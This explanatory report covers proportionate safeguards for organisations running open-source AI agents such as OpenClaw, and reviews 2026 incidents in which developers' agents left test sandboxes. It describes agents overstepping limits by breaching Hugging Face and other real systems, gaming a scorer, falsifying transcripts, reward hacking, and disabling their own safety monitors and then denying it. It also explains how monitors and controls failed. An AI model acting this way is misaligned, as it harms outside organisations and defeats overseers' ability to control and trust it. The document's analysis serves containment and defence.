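# Proportionate safeguards for organisations that run open-source AI agents

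## What is an open-source AI agent, and who controls each part of it?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little step-by-step direction from a person. For example, an agent can open a mailbox, find an invoice and write to the supplier, whereas a chatbot can answer a question about the invoice. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. A second piece of software, the harness, gives the model its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. An agent is open-source if its harness has a licence that lets anyone run and change it, whether the model is open or closed.

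The company or laboratory that trains a model is its developer, and the organisation that uses an agent in its own business is the deployer. In 2026, several developers of frontier models (the most advanced models) disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Many deployers run the same or comparable models with fewer staff and less protection. How they can address this risk depends on which parts of the agent they control.

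The best-known open-source agent is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users instruct through ordinary messaging apps. SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) compares it to a "digital secretary" that runs on the user's computer or in the cloud, and lists sorting an inbox and managing a calendar as typical tasks.

### One task, followed through the agent

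A hypothetical ten-person accountancy practice runs OpenClaw on a small computer in its office. The agent reads the emails that clients send to a shared address, looks up their records and drafts replies. A member of staff checks each draft before sending it. One client writes to ask how much tax she owes for the last quarter and when she has to pay.

OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, a page in the project's technical documentation, describes the route a message takes. The harness first attaches the message to a session, which is a running conversation with its own saved history. It then queues the message, because each session handles one turn at a time.

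The harness then builds the prompt, which is all the text the model will receive. OpenClaw starts with a built-in base prompt and adds material from the agent's skills and from files in its workspace. A skill is an add-on, often written by a third party, that tells an agent how to do a task and which tools to call; the practice might install one for looking up tax deadlines. The harness also adds the client's email, the earlier conversation and a description of each available tool. At least four parties have now written part of the prompt: OpenClaw's maintainers, the skill's author, the practice and the client.

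The model responds to this prompt with either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and the values to give it. Here the request might name the record-lookup tool and the client's reference number. The model cannot open the records itself. The harness compares the request with the tool's schema, a description of the form a valid request must have, and then runs the tool using the practice's credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder use an account). The schema check would catch a missing reference number but not a well-formed request for the wrong client's file.

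OpenClaw separates a model's request for an action from the action itself. If the model writes a complete tool call as ordinary text, the harness does not run it, and the model has to issue the call again through the proper interface. Text alone changes nothing outside the conversation, so the model can move an email or open a record only when the harness runs a tool call.

The harness adds the tool's result to the conversation and calls the model again. This time the model requests the tool that saves a draft reply, with the amount and due date filled in. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer or something stops the run, such as a time limit, so handling one short email can take several calls to the model. The harness keeps a record of the session. According to the documentation, if a turn ends after its tool calls without an answer, the harness can call the model once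 more without tools. If a tool failed and never succeeded on a retry, the harness also adds an instruction to report the failure and not to claim completion. This instruction is useful but doesn't guarantee that the model's reply will be accurate.

Hermes Agent, another open-source harness, has much the same functions as OpenClaw. According to *Agent Loop Internals*, published by the AI company Nous Research, which makes Hermes Agent, the harness assembles the prompt and the tool descriptions, selects the model provider, runs the tool calls and keeps the session history.

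### Who controls which part

The task above used a model, a harness, tools, skills, memory and credentials. A deployer has more control over some of these than others, and may have the right to change a part without being able to do so.

The practice can choose its model, but the model's developer decided how to train it. Most small deployers will use a hosted model, which runs on a provider's servers, and the harness will connect to it over the internet. The provider, often the developer itself, can change the model, retire it or close the deployer's account. It also receives every prompt, including any client emails it contains.

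The MIT licence allows anyone to use, copy, change and sell the code of OpenClaw, the practice's harness, as long as the copyright notice stays in place. By OpenClaw's own count, version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, contained over 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project. A ten-person accountancy practice will not review that many changes. It controls its harness's settings and when it installs updates, and relies on the maintainers for the rest.

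That reliance matters because the harness strongly affects what an agent can do. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), Australia's cyber security agency, describes harnesses as the engineered layer of planning, tool use and output checking around one or more models. It cites results on benchmarks such as CyberGym to argue that a good harness can matter as much as the model, and that a harness built around mid-tier models can match top-tier frontier models. Those results concern finding and exploiting flaws in software, so they are weak evidence of how well an agent answers tax questions. But they give a small deployer reason not to judge what its agent can do by the model alone.

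Tools are much easier to control because the deployer decides which ones to connect. OpenClaw also lets a plugin, a piece of added code, inspect each tool call before it runs and block it. The outside services that the tools reach have their own controls. For example, the practice's email provider may offer an account that can read messages but not delete them.

It is harder to say who controls an agent's skills. OpenClaw users can install skills from ClawHub, a public directory, and these are mostly written by strangers. The deployer chooses which skills to install, but someone else's instructions then become part of its prompts. Nous Research advertises Hermes Agent as an agent that builds its own skills as it learns a user's projects, so those instructions may not have been written by a person.

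Memory consists of saved conversations, notes and other files that the harness can put into later prompts. For a self-run agent, these files are stored on the deployer's machine, where staff can read, correct or delete them. But much of the content comes from the agent's own output and from people who have sent it messages, and a mistake in the files may still affect replies months later.

A small deployer has the most control over credentials. The practice issues them, decides what each one opens, and can cancel them in an afternoon without knowing anything about AI. It is also easy to grant too many, because an agent needs several before it can do anything. The freeCodeCamp tutorial *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* requires a key to Anthropic's hosted models, a WhatsApp account to link, a machine that stays on and some comfort with typed commands. It also notes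 that an owner can configure separate agents for separate channels, for instance one that has access to a calendar and another that has access only to product documentation. The practice could likewise use separate agents for its client inbox and its partners' diaries.

### Open source, open weights and three ways to run an agent

People often use "open" for both an agent's harness and its model, which causes confusion because the two are licensed separately. An open-source harness is program code that anyone may read and edit. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, anyone can download and run on their own machines. Editing a harness is ordinary programming, but nobody can read a model's parameters like code to see what it will do. An open-source harness works with either open-weight or closed models, and many people run OpenClaw,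 whose code is entirely open, with closed models such as Anthropic's Claude.

A deployer can run an agent in three main ways, which differ in who controls each part. It can buy a finished product from a developer that supplies both the model and the harness. It can install an open-source harness and connect it to a hosted model, as the example practice does. Or it can run both an open-source harness and an open-weight model on its own machines.

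| Part | Developer's finished product | Open-source harness, hosted model | Open-source harness, open-weight model on own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer trains and runs it | Deployer picks it; provider runs it | Deployer picks and runs it |
| Harness | Developer | Deployer, who relies on the maintainers | Deployer, who relies on the maintainers |
| Tools | Developer offers a set; deployer switches them on | Deployer | Deployer |
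| Skills | Developer decides what users may add | Deployer installs; outside authors often write | Deployer installs; outside authors often write |
| Memory | Usually on the developer's servers | On the deployer's machine, though prompts go to the provider | On the deployer's machine |
| Credentials | Deployer grants them; the product often stores them | Deployer | Deployer |

In the right-hand column, the deployer has the most control and the most work. Client data can stay in the building, apart from whatever the tools send out, and no provider can withdraw the model, but the deployer has to supply the hardware and keep it running. The chip company NVIDIA has made installation simple with NemoClaw, which, according to OpenClaw, sets up the harness, NVIDIA's open Nemotron models and a security layer with a single command. The announcement names Cadence, Siemens, Synopsys and Dassault Systèmes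 as users, all large engineering or software companies. It also mentions startups but doesn't name any, so it is weak evidence that a small office could run this setup.

Real products do not always fit one column. Microsoft sells an "always-on" agent, Microsoft Scout, as a finished product that contains OpenClaw's code. OpenClaw, in turn, lets users plug in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, as the harness for OpenAI's models. Those users then get Codex's own controls, including one that vets individual actions. A deployer can also rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. It can choose the host, but its prompts still go to somebody else's servers. A deployer should therefore establish who runs each part before relying on the label "open".

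### OpenClaw's history and spread

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. It was first called Warelay, then Clawdis in December and Clawdbot at the start of January 2026. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January after trademark complaints from Anthropic, then changed the name to OpenClaw three days later. Anyone searching for early reports needs the older names too.

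In February Steinberger joined OpenAI. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the project would be housed in a foundation with OpenAI's continued support. The OpenClaw Foundation is now a registered American non-profit with paid staff. Steinberger still makes the main decisions, especially technical ones, while leading a team at OpenAI. OpenAI is also a major donor, though the University of Michigan gives more. The foundation describes itself as neutral ground for every model and laboratory, but a sceptic could fairly doubt this because Steinberger works for one of those laboratories. The licence gives deployers a firmer assurance, since anyone may continue developing the existing code if the foundation changes direction, provided someone competent is willing to do it.

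Public interest in OpenClaw grew very fast and then levelled off. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, lets users mark a project with a star, much like bookmarking a page. The programmer Willison (2026) recorded 196,000 stars for OpenClaw on 15 February 2026, less than three months after the first code. OpenClaw's GitHub page showed 359,370 on 17 April, and GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) put the figure at about 388,000 on 26 August. The project thus gained some 163,000 stars in two months and only about 29,000 in the next four. Stars measure attention rather than use, since many people who star a project never install it. The foundation claims 4.5 million new "claws" a week, which would suggest enormous use, but it does not explain in its announcement what counts as a new claw or how many stay in service.

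It is also uncertain how many organisations use OpenClaw for business. Small firms and freelancers have used it to automate parts of finding customers, such as researching prospects, checking websites and connecting to customer records. Harvard D3's *Future Proof with AI* (2026) advises most business leaders against using it, arguing that developers built it for other developers, that it runs from typed commands, and that its risks outweigh its benefits. Version 2.0, released later, is simpler to install and has a rebuilt browser app, which makes it less difficult to use. Easier installation does not by itself reduce the risks, and it brings in owners with less technical knowledge than the early ones had.

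### Containment, least privilege and proportionate safeguards

Containment means keeping an agent within the systems and permissions it was given. If the practice's agent is allowed to use only the client inbox and the records system, containment has failed if it reaches the payroll server, whether an attacker steered it there or it got there in a way nobody foresaw.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its task needs. The agent in the example has to read incoming mail, look up client records and save drafts. It does not need to send mail, change records or use the bank account, so it would have no credentials for these. Least privilege sets the boundary of the agent's access, and containment keeps the agent within it. Neither ensures that the agent does good work within that boundary, where it could still put one client's figures into a letter to another.

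A safeguard is proportionate when its cost and effort match the harm it prevents and the organisation's means. A round-the-clock security team would make the practice safer but would cost more than the agent could save. Giving the agent a read-only login to the records system takes perhaps an hour and prevents it from corrupting any record, however badly a run goes.

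## How far can frontier developers contain their own models?

In 2026 frontier developers kept most of their test runs inside the intended limits, but they were often slow to notice the exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. The best-documented cases come from cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. To see the model's full ability, the developer switches off some of the protections its customers get, such as classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests). The developer then relies solely on the sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and the people watching it to prevent harm.

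### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks about exploiting software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal research model trained to persist at long tasks and work with other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, both ran without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that its products have. The sandbox gave agents no direct internet access, but it let them fetch software packages from Artifactory, a package store that many test environments shared.

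The first warning signs came in May. During a training run on 8 May, an agent without internet access received a spreadsheet task that needed files from the internet. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. Within days, other agents were leaving notes for each other in Artifactory, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team saw examples of both the notes and the internet access around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that the run could continue.

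Agents then overloaded Artifactory, which went down on 4 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that the outage prompted an investigation, which the alert had not done. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter access and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July.

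Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, later examined the following days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These counts are estimates. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

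Between 11 and 13 July, agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, by combining login tokens that its users had left exposed in public with flaws in its own software. They ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and copied four private code repositories, credentials and some internal data. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters, or groups of linked machines. They also used an account on a second, unnamed service and an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI's own research systems were no better protected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring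 tool.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's tools raised an alert about its own research systems. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about credentials the agents had taken and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of those credentials. It had taken OpenAI nine days to recognise the attack as its own, and almost eight weeks had passed since its agents first reached the internet without permission.

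OpenAI blocked ExploitGym the same day, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It has since removed Artifactory from the affected environment, moved risky model code into virtual machines and begun adding a second, independent layer of network controls. It has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluation, and expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a problem within 30 minutes. A source told Reuters that OpenAI moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This result is encouraging, but the company built and checked the system already knowing what the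 attack looked like.

### Anthropic's three breached organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that on three occasions Claude models reached the internet while working with an outside company's test environment and then entered an organisation's real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and that the company was Irregular.

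Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve data hidden on another machine. The models ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the environment connected, according to eWeek's *Claude AI Models Compromised Real Systems After Test Environment Was Misconfigured* (2026). In one case Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public directory from which programmers install code. The package stayed there for about an hour, according to the National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Claude Accessed Real Organizations During AI Security Testing*.

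Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found unauthorised access in six, or about one in 23,500 (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*). Four of the six affected the same organisation, according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*. The review covered every run in which Claude could potentially have reached the internet, so the rate is weak evidence of how often a model with a clear route to a real target would attack it.

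Anthropic found the earliest incident about three months after it happened in April. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations, brought in METR to help investigate, and planned stronger containment, wider monitoring of transcripts and closer oversight of outside test environments. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also mentions a temporary halt in training.

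### Meta, Google and OpenAI's later disclosures

Much less is public about the other two developers. Meta has said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, but neither Axios nor KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) identifies the model, the target or how long detection took. The evidence on Google is weaker. In *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily*, Cross (2026) wrote that a Gemini model had left its test environment and accessed real systems, but the sentence does not separate this case from Anthropic's three. These reports give too little detail to draw conclusions about what caused either case.

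OpenAI, by contrast, kept finding more incidents. On 7 September, Collins (2026) reported in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* that the company had known for weeks about agents taking over a German forum. Nine days later, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents, and Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, described a new process for reporting such problems internally. By early October, according to Cross, the company had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised agent activity and was spending $500,000 a day reviewing its records.

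OpenAI's agents accessed Australia's Medicare portal, among other places, in June. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. Unless officials had spotted the access themselves, they could not check what the agents had seen or close the security gap during that time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* includes the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack.

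The broadest pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Holding back a finished model is expensive, so the decision suggests that OpenAI did not trust outer barriers alone to contain a model that oversteps its scope.

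The next disclosures concerned ordinary office work. In early October, two agents on internal coding jobs switched off or removed safety monitoring, and one then denied it, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). On 18 November, OpenAI reported that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Neither case involved a breach of an outside system, but both show that unwanted actions are not limited to hacking tests.

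California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had made public, though the number doesn't show how many of those agents reached anyone else's systems. OpenAI told NPR that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. The same week, it named four outside organisations, including METR, that will examine its models and safeguards from inside.

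### How often agents overstep when they have the chance

The developers' disclosures mostly list failures, so it is hard to judge how common the behaviour is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, produced a more useful figure in August. It carried out 122 runs with internet access on and classifiers off, and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of them.

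That is about one run in twelve, some two thousand times the rate in Anthropic's review. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI deliberately gave its agents a connection and counted any unsanctioned action, which may be far less serious than a break-in. Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to real organisations, among many runs that may never have had a working connection. Neither rate applies directly to an agent that sorts invoices. AISI's result does show that when the connection is open and the classifiers are off, agents overstep often enough for it to be seen in a modest number of runs.

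### Why containment failed

Configuration errors are the simplest cause and explain Anthropic's cases most fully. The test environment had an internet connection when it was supposed to have none. Nobody had checked this well enough, perhaps because responsibility was divided between Anthropic and its testing partner. OpenAI made similar mistakes. It gave many test environments the same Artifactory credential, so agents that were supposed to be separate shared an account. Sources in the Reuters report relayed by Mediafax also said researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check each time. OpenAI replied that it regularly checks the security of those tools.

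Artifactory itself was the second weak point at OpenAI. It needed internet access, and the agents needed access to it, so any serious flaw in it could give them a way out even though the sandbox blocked direct connections. After the July outage, OpenAI removed the shared credential and blocked the paths it knew agents had used, but there were other flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, had known about. Fixing individual flaws left the route through Artifactory in place until OpenAI later removed the service from the environment.

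Even so, better monitoring could have limited the damage. OpenAI already used software to check its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but the software covered research runs less than internal coding work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that the monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. Anthropic had the necessary transcripts but found the breaches only when it went back to look for them.

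OpenAI's monitoring did produce some warnings, but staff failed to respond to them adequately. One team had seen the message board and the unauthorised internet access in May. The on-call staff who handled the alert on 27 June knew that agents were using Artifactory to move through the network, but let the evaluation continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board even after the outage. Stopping the run on 27 June would have meant losing some test results, but it would have given OpenAI two weeks to investigate before the attack on Hugging Face began.

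The remaining cause lies in the models. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Some of these are probably impossible because the flaw cannot be exploited. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the total, but they were 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Hard tasks tend to take longer, so the two effects are difficult to separate, but both suggest that agents kept trying after they had run out of legitimate options.

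Training had encouraged this. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for successful results so that it repeats whatever produced them. OpenAI's later review found cases where a model had earned its reward by tampering with the test environment, and this kind of probing became more frequent during one training run. Researchers use the term reward hacking when a model earns its reward in a way its trainers did not intend. OpenAI suggested a related explanation for the October monitoring cases, that they might be examples of "benign" over-persistence, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), but said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

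### The dispute over what the incidents show

OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" about advanced agents operating without sufficient safeguards, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. OpenAI argues in its technical report that defenders can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs people to direct it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also sees the incidents as significant losses of control and has warned that similar events could happen in financial markets. The newsletter Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

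Others put more weight on ordinary mistakes. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Dubach stresses the system's design, in which a service that agents were allowed to use became a path to the internet. Writing on 23 July, a month before the detailed reports came out, Hamiel (2026) accepted in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* that AI is making real advances in offensive security, but urged his colleagues to keep the incident in perspective.

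The facts of the OpenAI case partly support each side. The shared credentials, the alert nobody acted on and the hasty restart were all avoidable, and none of them required an exceptional model. But these errors don't explain how agents found a new way out on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, or how quickly they moved through a professionally run company's servers. A weaker model would probably have stayed inside the environment, though this one might have too without a shared route to the internet. Both parties also stand to gain from their own accounts. OpenAI's draws attention to its models' abilities and away from its missed alerts, while California is asking a court for penalties. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

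Accounts also differ on what the agents were doing. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped to write its account of the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of finding the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some of the agents' recorded reasoning acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and about 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated contained small falsified passages. These findings are compatible with Carreira's view that the agents meant no damage, but they show that the agents did more than overstep an unstated limit by accident.

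Anthropic maintains that its models used an open path and did not break out of a sandbox. That is a fair description of how they reached the internet, but an open connection did not give them permission to enter other organisations' systems. The false instructions may partly explain why they did so, since a model told that everything around it is simulated may treat a real company as part of the exercise. Even so, the models did not stop when they encountered real systems, and the test relied entirely on a network setting to keep them away. The correct setting would have prevented all six runs. OpenAI did block direct internet access, but its agents still got out through a service it had left within their reach.

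## Which of a developer's safeguards still protect an organisation that runs its own agent?

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they were running without most of the protections that the company's products have. An organisation that installs an open-source harness gives up some of the same protections, and one that also installs an open-weight model gives up most of them. Which safeguards the organisation keeps depends on whether each one runs inside the model, in the harness or on the provider's servers.

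### Where each safeguard runs

Training is the only safeguard that stays with the model and works under any harness, because its effects are in the model's parameters. A developer can train a model to decline harmful requests and to stop when a task would take it outside its permissions. This protection is easy to overrate. An office mostly needs a model that stays within its permissions on harmless tasks, and a model can learn to refuse to write malware without learning to do that.

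The system prompt, the text that a model receives before each conversation, comes from the harness. According to OpenAI, the system prompts in Codex encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The accountancy practice never sends Codex's prompts, even if it pays for the same model, because OpenClaw supplies its own base prompt.

Harness rules control what happens after the model outputs a tool call. In Codex's "auto-review" mode, a separate model examines any tool call that needs elevated permissions, then either sends it to the user for confirmation or blocks it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran auto-review over records of the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. The records can't show what these very persistent agents would have tried after a block. OpenClaw users who use Codex as their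 harness keep this control, but others need a substitute.

Input and output classifiers usually run on the provider's servers, so a deployer that replaces the harness can still benefit from them. They screen for dangerous subjects such as hacking and biological weapons, so they would not flag a polite letter containing another client's tax figures.

Provider-side monitoring is similarly limited. The provider receives the agent's prompts and the model's requests for tools, and can look for signs of misuse across many conversations. But it doesn't know which records the practice meant the agent to open, and it can't see what else happens on the practice's computer. If the provider finds misuse, it can suspend the account, which protects other people from the agent. But a mistaken suspension would leave the practice without its agent in the middle of a working day.

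A provider can also correct or withdraw a hosted model for every customer at once, but it cannot do this for a copy on a deployer's own machine.

| Safeguard | Developer's finished product | Open-source harness, hosted model | Open-source harness, open-weight model on own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse or stop | Kept | Kept | Kept, unless somebody has removed it |
| Developer's system prompt | Kept | Lost; the harness and the deployer supply their own | Lost; the harness and the deployer supply their own |
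| Developer's harness rules | Kept, if switched on | Lost, unless the deployer plugs in the developer's harness | Usually lost; the deployer can add its own |
| Input and output classifiers | Kept | Usually kept; the provider decides | Lost; the deployer can add its own |
| Provider-side monitoring | Kept | Kept, for what passes through the provider's servers | Lost |
| Account suspension | Kept | Kept | Lost |
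| Withdrawal or correction of the model | Provider does it | Provider does it | Deployer has to install a replacement |

A deployer that rents an open-weight model from a host falls between the last two columns. The host can add classifiers and monitoring but may choose not to, so the deployer has to ask whether it has.

In the middle column, the provider still supplies five of the seven safeguards, but the two missing ones are those most concerned with how an agent behaves during an ordinary task. Anthropic argues that an agent's behaviour depends on its model, harness, tools and environment together, and that a poorly configured harness can expose even a well-trained model to exploitation.

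### OpenAI's hundredfold result

OpenAI has tried to measure how much the harness and system prompt matter. After the Hugging Face attack, it created an evaluation of how often a model working on ExploitGym tasks compromises computer systems outside the task. It compared its production setup with the lightweight, generic prompts it uses to test research models. OpenAI reports that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt. In the same report, it also describes a fall to less than 1% of the baseline with the Codex harness and system prompt. Both figures may come from the same experiment.

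The effect is very large, but it is relative to the baseline. If 20 runs in 100 had compromised something at the baseline, a hundredfold fall would still leave one run in 500. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, so even at that rate it could have had dozens of break-ins.

OpenAI tested its own models after an incident that had embarrassed it, and it calls the experiments preliminary. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its products are much safer than its test environment. The comparison changed the harness and the prompt together, so it is unclear which caused most of the difference. Still, the basic finding is plausible. The model had the same training in both conditions but behaved very differently when the software and instructions around it changed.

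A deployer that replaces OpenAI's harness can no longer rely on this result. That does not necessarily mean its own agent is 100 times more dangerous, because OpenClaw's base prompt and controls may provide some of the same protection. OpenAI's comparison did not include OpenClaw or Hermes Agent, so it does not show whether they are closer to the production setup or to the lightweight one.

The practice can make up for part of the loss by spending less than an hour writing its own instructions. These would list the systems the agent may use and tell it to stop and report when it cannot finish a task by permitted means. The model may still ignore them. The practice would also need to try the agent on a few awkward tasks after each major update, since a new version of the harness can change the base prompt.

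A deployer can learn even less from the result about how often an agent oversteps when it does office work. ExploitGym is a hacking test with tasks that may be impossible, and OpenAI let some agents use far more reasoning than its products allow. These conditions all raise the baseline rate of overstepping. For an agent that drafts replies to clients, the baseline is unknown and probably far lower, so a hundredfold difference might mean one fewer incident a year or one fewer a century.

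### What a deployer gains and loses with open weights

Organisations have good reasons to run an open-weight model on their own machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists private hosting, which sends no data back to the model's provider, and freedom to adapt the model to a task. It adds that nobody can change or retire the model once it is in use. The accountancy practice's model will therefore not change halfway through the filing season, and a test the practice ran in March will still be informative in September, provided the harness has not changed either.

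The best-known drawback of open models is that anyone with the parameters can remove the refusal training, often easily. This matters most when the person running the model wants to misuse it. An accountancy practice has no reason to do this, so its main risk here is downloading a copy that somebody else has modified. It can reduce that risk by getting the model from its original publisher.

The original model may not have strong refusals to begin with. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of the ten tasks involving building exploits that it was given as an agent. Its refusals therefore seem to depend heavily on how a request is worded.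 The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar result from the non-profit SaferAI. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 attempted every offensive hacking and sensitive biology task, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test.

Closed models have serious weaknesses too. Researchers at the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably defeat a model's refusals, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company that hosts its own model can correct such a weakness for all its customers. With an open-weight model, the publisher has to release a new version, and every deployer has to hear about it and install it. A downloaded model stays the same until the deployer replaces it, which makes testing easier but also leaves its flaws in place. Attackers can download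 an identical copy and try attacks on it for as long as they like without a provider noticing.

Deployers can add back some protection by screening content with classifiers. OpenAI has published safety classifiers that anyone can run, and the French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. But David Krueger, a professor of AI safety at the research institute Mila, told Fortune (2025) that publishing such classifiers also makes it easier to develop ways around them. Screening content also doesn't change what the agent can access, so an agent that has the password to the payroll server still has it after every message has passed the check.

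### How far open-weight models lag behind

The lag determines how well a deployer's agent will do its work. It also indicates roughly when models that nobody supervises will have the abilities that caused trouble in the developers' tests.

Estimates of open models' lag behind closed ones vary with the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January at four months on its index of general capability. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July, AISI tested only hacking skills and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of six to seven months in hacking skills as of October, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

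CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. CAISI's longer estimates may partly reflect its use of some unpublished tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Public problems may have been in a model's training data, so a deployer should trust a trial on its own work more than a publisher's own benchmark scores.

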